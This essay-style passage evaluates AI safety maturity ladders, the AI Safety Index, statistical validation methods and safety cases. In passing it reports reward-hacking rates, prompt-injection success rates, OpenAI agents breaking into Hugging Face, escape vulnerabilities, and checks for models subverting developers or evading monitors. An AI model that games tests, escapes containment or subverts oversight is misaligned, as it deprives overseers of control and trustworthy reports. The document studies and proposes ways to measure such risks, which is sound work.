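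Chinese developers could also complain that they work under binding rules on matters such as security assessments and labelling, which may give them less reason to publish voluntary frameworks. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for this reason. The reviewers still wanted the three Chinese companies to publish frameworks, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Both points seem fair, since following the law is a safeguard, but outsiders can't judge a company's plans for risks that the law doesn't cover unless the company describes them.

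The sharpest dispute concerns military use. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. In June, before the index came out, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about the strike. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, considered this a central contradiction in the index. A company can earn a good relative grade for safety practices even if a customer uses its product in a way that causes serious harm, though many readers will assume otherwise. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also face US allegations of military ties, which they deny.

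### Better grades without safer systems

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2024 that the index was not meant to shame anybody, but the institute now describes the index's aim as creating "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Companies therefore have a reason to improve their grades as cheaply as possible, much like contractors pursuing a Capability Maturity Model level.

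Publishing a document is often the easiest way to raise a grade. Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and two of those concern the written policy, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have published. If Mistral already had a good internal policy, publishing it could raise the company's grade without making its staff or models any safer. Reviewers can partly correct for this. For instance, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising it.

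Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks is a more troubling example, because it rose from C+ to B− in the period when the company replaced its pledge to pause with a more conditional promise. At least one reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers praised the additional reports and outside reviews that came with the new policy, and these may explain the better grade. A company's grade can thus rise when it discloses more about its safeguards, even if it weakens its promise to use them.

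A change of method can have the same effect. The Summer 2026 edition added two indicators to Current Harms, one for major incidents and one for military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. If a company averaged a C, or 2.0, on the original seven indicators and got an A on both new ones, a reviewer who weighted all nine equally would raise its grade to 2.4, or C+, even if its conduct hadn't changed. Comparisons between editions would be more reliable if the institute also published each new grade as calculated from the old indicators alone. It could account for changes in the panel by having new and returning reviewers grade some of the same evidence.

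Disclosure is still valuable because a published threshold lets employees and journalists notice when a company ignores it, and a published test lets other researchers find mistakes in it. But these benefits depend on somebody checking. A rating could give separate scores for what a company says it does and what outsiders have confirmed.

### Whether better grades mean fewer failures

Only one of the index's six domains, Current Harms, covers demonstrated outcomes. A company with an F in that domain and a B in every other would score 2.5 overall, which is a C+, the same grade as Anthropic's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns against treating the scores as certifications of how safely a particular model performs.

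The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment, using evidence up to early June. By then, OpenAI staff had already missed early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. This shows how little an assessor can learn from published material about what is happening inside a company. The ranking may still be right, since other companies may have missed worse.

Counting incidents wouldn't settle the matter because, as with workplace accidents, the count depends on what gets reported. Tests by outsiders don't depend on reporting. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The benchmarks cover risks such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in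 material the model reads.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. This roughly matches the index, which puts OpenAI and Anthropic far above xAI. But Google DeepMind ranks third in the index, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, in 62.8 per cent of cases.

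iAfrica reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the most resistant to prompt injection. Attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, respectively. These results can't establish whether better grades predict safer behaviour, because they cover so few companies and include Google models released after the index stopped collecting evidence. But they show that one company's products can differ greatly, so a customer choosing between Google's models would learn more from the test results than from Google DeepMind's C grade.

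## What the ladders share and how one could be validated

Readers can compare Google DeepMind's grade with its models' test results because outsiders measured both. Few maturity models in AI safety have been checked even that much. The table compares nine maturity models and leaves out SafeWork-R1, a training experiment, and Scientist AI, a proposed design, because neither has levels for rating other systems.

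| Maturity model | What it rates | What a higher level means | Who assigns it | Must levels come in order? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Maturity Model (CMM) | Software organisations | A better-controlled process | Authorised appraisers | Yes | Many studies of cost and quality, few with good controls |
| Safety culture ladder | Companies with dangerous work | Safety is a larger part of daily work | Assessors or the company's own staff | Yes | Very little on accidents |
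| AI-45° levels | AI systems | Trustworthiness in harder jobs | So far, the designers | Yes | Arguments |
| R²AI | AI systems and safety methods | Safety that adapts more, needs less supervision and has stronger proof | No assessor named | Yes | Arguments |
| Guaranteed Safe AI scales | Approaches to safety | A better world model, specification or verifier | Anyone who applies the descriptions | No | Proofs about some hardware and software |
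| AI Safety Levels | AI models and their safeguards | A more dangerous model with stronger protection | Anthropic | No | Tests of models and safeguards, with some outside review |
| Maturity model based on NIST's framework | Organisations that build or use AI | Broader and more regular risk management | Any assessor | No | Two worked examples and some practice runs |
| Trust Calibration Maturity Model | A system for one task | More work to establish and protect trustworthiness | An expert who knows the system | No | Two worked examples |
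| AI Safety Index | AI developers | Better practices, plans and results | A panel of outside experts | No | A rough match with one set of tests |

Four of the nine are ladders. Two of them rate organisations and have a long record. Only arguments support the other two, which rate AI systems.

### What goes into one level

The same level number can mean very different things across schemes. Under the CMM, a law that required "at least level 3" would require a standard engineering process. Under R²AI it would require a system that reasons about risks, and under Anthropic's scheme, a fairly dangerous model.

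Ratings of methods, systems and organisations are also easy to confuse. Suppose a bank has a mathematical proof that its fraud detector never freezes an account without recording a reason. Proof is a top-level method in R²AI, but the detector may still freeze the wrong accounts, and the bank may have nobody to answer customers who complain. An assessor could reasonably give the method, the detector and the bank three different ratings.

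R²AI also puts several properties on one scale. Sun and colleagues describe its levels as increasing "adaptivity, autonomy, and assurance", and the safeguards are also supposed to move from outside the system to inside it. Take just three properties and give each of them three grades:

- location: outside the system, partly inside, or inside
- adaptability: fixed, updated by people, or self-updating
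- support: tests, a statistical limit on risk, or proof

Three properties with three grades each give 27 possible combinations. A ladder that never lowers a grade can include at most seven of them, because each step must raise at least one grade and only six increases are possible. An assessor who finds a system with a combination that isn't on the ladder has to decide which property matters most. Three separate scores would describe all 27 combinations. Mixing the properties in one ladder may also help explain why training on human feedback could move from the second layer of the 2024 framework to the first level of R²AI without any change to the method itself.

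### Five tests

A ladder should pass five tests before anyone relies on it for an important decision:

1. Assessors who see the same evidence assign the same level.
2. The levels come in the claimed order.
3. The level measures something other than capability.
4. Higher levels predict fewer or milder failures in cases the designers haven't seen.
5. The level keeps its meaning once people try to reach it.

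Agreement needs a correction for luck. Suppose two assessors rate 100 chatbots, and each puts 80 at level 1 and 20 at level 2. If they assigned those levels at random, they would still agree on about 68. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the assessors agree on 80 of the 100 chatbots, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Their 80 per cent agreement is therefore only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

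For the capability test, researchers would compare equally capable systems at different levels of the ladder, because many safety benchmarks turned out to rank models much as capability benchmarks do. When the ladder rates organisations, they should hold size and money constant instead.

The last test requires some checks that developers can't see in advance. Suppose level 3 products fail 2 per cent of these hidden checks and level 2 products fail 5 per cent. A regulator then makes level 3 compulsory, and most products reach it within a year. If level 3 products now fail 5 per cent of comparable hidden checks, companies have learned to meet the criteria without making their products safer.

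### Checking the order

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman developed a way to score how well real cases fit a cumulative order such as a ladder. The table shows this scoring for an invented ladder and five invented systems.

| System | 1: Safety training | 2: Monitor that can stop it | 3: Reasoning about risks | 4: Proof of a safety rule | Judgements that break the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
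| Customer chatbot | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Home robot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Research assistant | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Lift controller | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |

Five systems judged on four levels give 20 judgements. The last column counts the fewest judgements that would have to change for a system to fit the ladder. The home robot, for example, would fit if it also reasoned about risks. Three judgements break the order, so the ladder's "reproducibility" is

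1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

The customary minimum is 0.90, so this ladder fails.

Reproducibility can be high simply because nearly every system passes level 1 and hardly any passes level 4, which leaves few possible breaks. In the example, someone who knew only which answer was more common at each level could guess 13 of the 20 judgements correctly. Predictions from the ladder are correct for 17, so they remove four of the seven mistakes. That is 57 per cent, below the minimum of 60 per cent that researchers usually want.

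Even perfect reproducibility wouldn't show that each level depends on the one below. Nearly every company with a website also has a telephone, but it doesn't need the telephone to build the website. To show dependence, researchers would have to leave out a lower level and see whether the higher one still works.

### What Rasch analysis adds

Guttman's method counts every exception as an error. The Rasch model, which Lahrmann and colleagues used to build levels from survey data, allows for some exceptions and predicts how common they should be. It puts an organisation's ability and a practice's difficulty on the same scale. An organisation with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of using a practice with difficulty 0 and a 12 per cent chance of using one with difficulty 3. The chance that it uses the hard practice but not the easy one is 0.12 × 0.27, or about 3 per cent. If researchers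 found this reversal in 20 per cent of such organisations, they would have good reason to doubt that the two practices belong on one scale.

The model also estimates how far apart the levels are. Moving from level 1 to level 2 might be three times as hard as moving from level 2 to level 3, even though the numbering implies equal steps.

Dekleva and Drehmer (1997), in *Measuring Software Engineering Evolution*, applied the model to key practices from SEI's early work on software maturity. They found that answers from a long study of software maintenance fitted the model, which let them estimate how likely an organisation at any point on the scale was to use each practice. They offered the result as an alternative way to understand how software organisations develop.

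The fit is evidence that the practices have a common direction, which nobody has yet shown for AI safety methods. It is weaker evidence for SEI's five levels, because a continuous scale of difficulty has no natural steps. It also doesn't show that organisations with the harder practices write better software.

*Process Maturity Model*, a short note by Dekleva and Drehmer (1998), matches the CMM's five levels to five steps in building a measurement: idea, observation, construction of a variable, measurement, and analysis of how well the data fit. By that comparison, the AI-45° levels and R²AI are still at level 1, the idea stage.

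### Results so far

In the next table, "untested" means no published test appears to exist, and "doubtful" means there is a specific reason to expect trouble. For the three maturity models that rate organisations' general practices, the capability column covers whether the rating is distinct from the organisation's size and resources.

| Maturity model | Assessors agree | Order holds | Distinct from capability | Predicts failures | Keeps its meaning |
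|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMM | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| Safety culture ladder | Doubtful | Untested | Untested | Barely tested | Doubtful |
| AI-45° levels | Doubtful | Untested | Doubtful | Untested | Untested |
| R²AI | Doubtful | Doubtful | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Guaranteed Safe AI scales | Untested | Not claimed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| AI Safety Levels | Doubtful | Not claimed | No, by design | Untested | Doubtful |
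| Maturity model based on NIST's framework | Doubtful | Not claimed | Untested | Untested | Doubtful |
| Trust Calibration Maturity Model | Untested | Not claimed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| AI Safety Index | Unclear | Not claimed | Unclear | Barely tested | Doubtful |

The CMM has the best record, but it hasn't clearly passed any of the tests. Its practices fit a Rasch scale, and higher levels were associated with lower effort and better quality, but the studies only partly ruled out other explanations. Its appraisers share a method, which makes agreement more likely but doesn't show that they agree.

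Anthropic's levels are meant to track dangerous capability, so that result shouldn't count against them. Agreement is a bigger problem for them, judging by how wide METR's estimate for the automated-research threshold is.

The Future of Life Institute could easily report how closely reviewers agree on the AI Safety Index by publishing a kappa or similar statistic, without revealing any reviewer's grades.

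### A study that researchers could run now

R²AI's first three levels would be a practical place to start, because developers can already train a model on human feedback, monitor it, and teach it to reason about risks. Researchers could take ten openly available models that already have alignment training and build four versions of each, for a total of 40 systems: one with nothing added, one with a monitor, one with training to reason about risks, and one with both.

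Three assessors would rate every system separately, using the same documents and no test results. The researchers would publish the ratings before testing began. A different team would then write ordinary tasks and attacks, keep them secret, and decide in advance how to score the severity of each failure. The researchers could fit an equation such as

log-odds of failure = a + b × capability + c × level.

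If the ladder works, *c* will be negative. If *c* is close to zero, the level adds nothing to what capability already predicts. A similar analysis of severity would show whether the remaining failures are milder.

The researchers would decide which systems get which safeguards, so this study would avoid much of the selection bias in the CMM studies. It would also test the order directly. Here are two possible sets of failure rates.

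| Possible result | Nothing added | Monitor only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order doesn't matter | 10% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Reasoning needs the monitor | 10% | 6% | 10% | 3% |

In the top row, training a model to reason about risks halves the failure rate with or without a monitor, so a developer could start with either. In the bottom row, the training helps only when a monitor is already in place, as the ladder implies.

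To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 6 per cent failure rate from a 3 per cent one, the researchers would need about 750 independent tasks per version. Testing 40 systems would take 30,000 runs. That is a lot for people to read, but automated tests could manage it with human checks on a sample. Ten models is still a small sample, and a result that held for only one family of models wouldn't support a general ladder.

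Testing whether the levels keep their meaning would take longer. The researchers could publish the criteria, offer a prize for reaching level 3, and test again a year later with new hidden tasks.

Ratings of organisations need a different study, which could draw on the thousands of hospitals, banks and public agencies that use AI. Assessors could rate several hundred of them with the maturity model based on NIST's framework, and independent auditors could then look for failures over the next two years. The auditors would need to search records themselves instead of relying on reported incidents.

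### Too few catastrophes to count

Neither study would show whether a ladder predicts catastrophes. Suppose developers at a low level each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, and developers at a high level have a 0.1 per cent chance. A tenfold reduction would be an enormous achievement. But if researchers followed ten developers at each level for ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe at either level would be

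0.99^100 × 0.999^100 ≈ 0.33.

A third of the time, then, the study would have no catastrophes to compare. If there were just one, it would happen at the low level half the time even if the ladder were worthless. Five catastrophes, all at the low level, would be fairly convincing, because a worthless ladder would match that pattern only once in 32 times. With ten low-level developers, five catastrophes would take about 50 years on average.

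Researchers therefore have to count smaller failures, such as an agent using a password without permission. This is reasonable if the same weaknesses cause small failures and large ones. It is least reliable for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do something drastic, because that model would have few small failures to count. The systems also change, so a ladder that predicted the failures of 2026 models might not predict those of later models with untested abilities.

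### Safety cases

A regulator deciding about one system may not need a ladder. The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries such as car making and healthcare also use them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

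Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order medicines. The top claim might be that the agent won't cause a patient serious harm. The developer lists the ways it could, such as ordering the wrong dose, and explains how the hospital controls each one. Perhaps a pharmacist approves every unusual dose. The evidence could include a trial in which the agent placed 5,000 correct orders. The developer then has to explain why that evidence supports the claim, and the argument will have a gap if all 5,000 orders were for adults and the hospital also treats children.

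*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes three types of safety argument. An inability argument is that the system can't cause a given harm, a control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it, and an alignment argument is that the system wouldn't try.

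These types only partly match the contrast between external and intrinsic safety. Control usually relies on guardrails, and alignment is intrinsic. Inability may be intrinsic too, but it may also mean that the model is weak. A developer can use whichever argument is true without making the others first. The 2026 paper is consistent with an earlier proposal by Balesni and colleagues, who cautiously assume that the AI is misaligned and make no alignment argument.

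### Objections from inside and outside the field

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI tend to begin when the model is ready, and often rest on tests that found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers make decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing the finished aircraft is one step among many. They want AI developers to start the safety case with the design and continue it until they retire the system.

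They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that approves a decision already made. In one published example, researchers claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and gave evidence, but no argument connecting it to the claim.

Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could make one convincing case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout a system's life, and that engineers keep reviewing military equipment until it leaves service. That is a good description of how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt's worry still has some force, because a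 team whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a motive to look for supporting evidence.

A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". Multiplying probability by severity doesn't help much if the worst outcome is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction would appear to be infinite, which would make even a tiny probability unacceptable. British safety law instead uses the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer keeps reducing the risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Somebody still has to judge what is disproportionate, and most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are not the ones who would pay to reduce that risk.

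Levels can still be useful within a safety case. Feakins and colleagues suggest that industry standards for AI Safety Levels could set out what each hazard requires, as ISO 26262 does for car parts. The developer would then have to argue that its system meets the requirement.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI moved towards using safety cases in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

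The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing described the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

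The dissent report answers Greenblatt's worry well because it gives somebody the job of arguing the other side. But all of these people work for OpenAI, and their veto is useful only if they are willing to use it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Covering reinforcement learning fills part of the gap that Feakins and colleagues found, but they also object to making separate safety cases for different stages of a system's life, because decisions at one stage affect the next.

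Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried that it relied on listing risks, since a list can't include a danger nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This rule would also help validate a ladder, because there are many more blocked attempts to study than successful ones.

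OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in its internal system three weeks later. The significance of such a finding is easier to see in a safety case than on a ladder. If the case depends on the claim that a model can't escape its test environment, a new escape route directly undermines that claim, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause the affected training. The same discovery might not change the system's level on a ladder.

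By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that containment and monitoring matter most during training, when the company is less sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as the model gains access to more people and tools. The emphasis therefore shifts partly from external to intrinsic safety, much as it does on the ladders, but the shift happens separately for each model and the external layers stay in place.

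OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

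An outsider could refute any of these claims with a single good example, but it is harder to refute a claim that a system has reached "evolutionary reflection". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence from its reports if it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought their access fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

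Safety cases also need validation. Reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and catastrophes are too rare to show whether approved systems are safer. Researchers could at least plant flaws in a set of safety cases, such as the missing data on children in the hospital example, and count how many the reviewers find.
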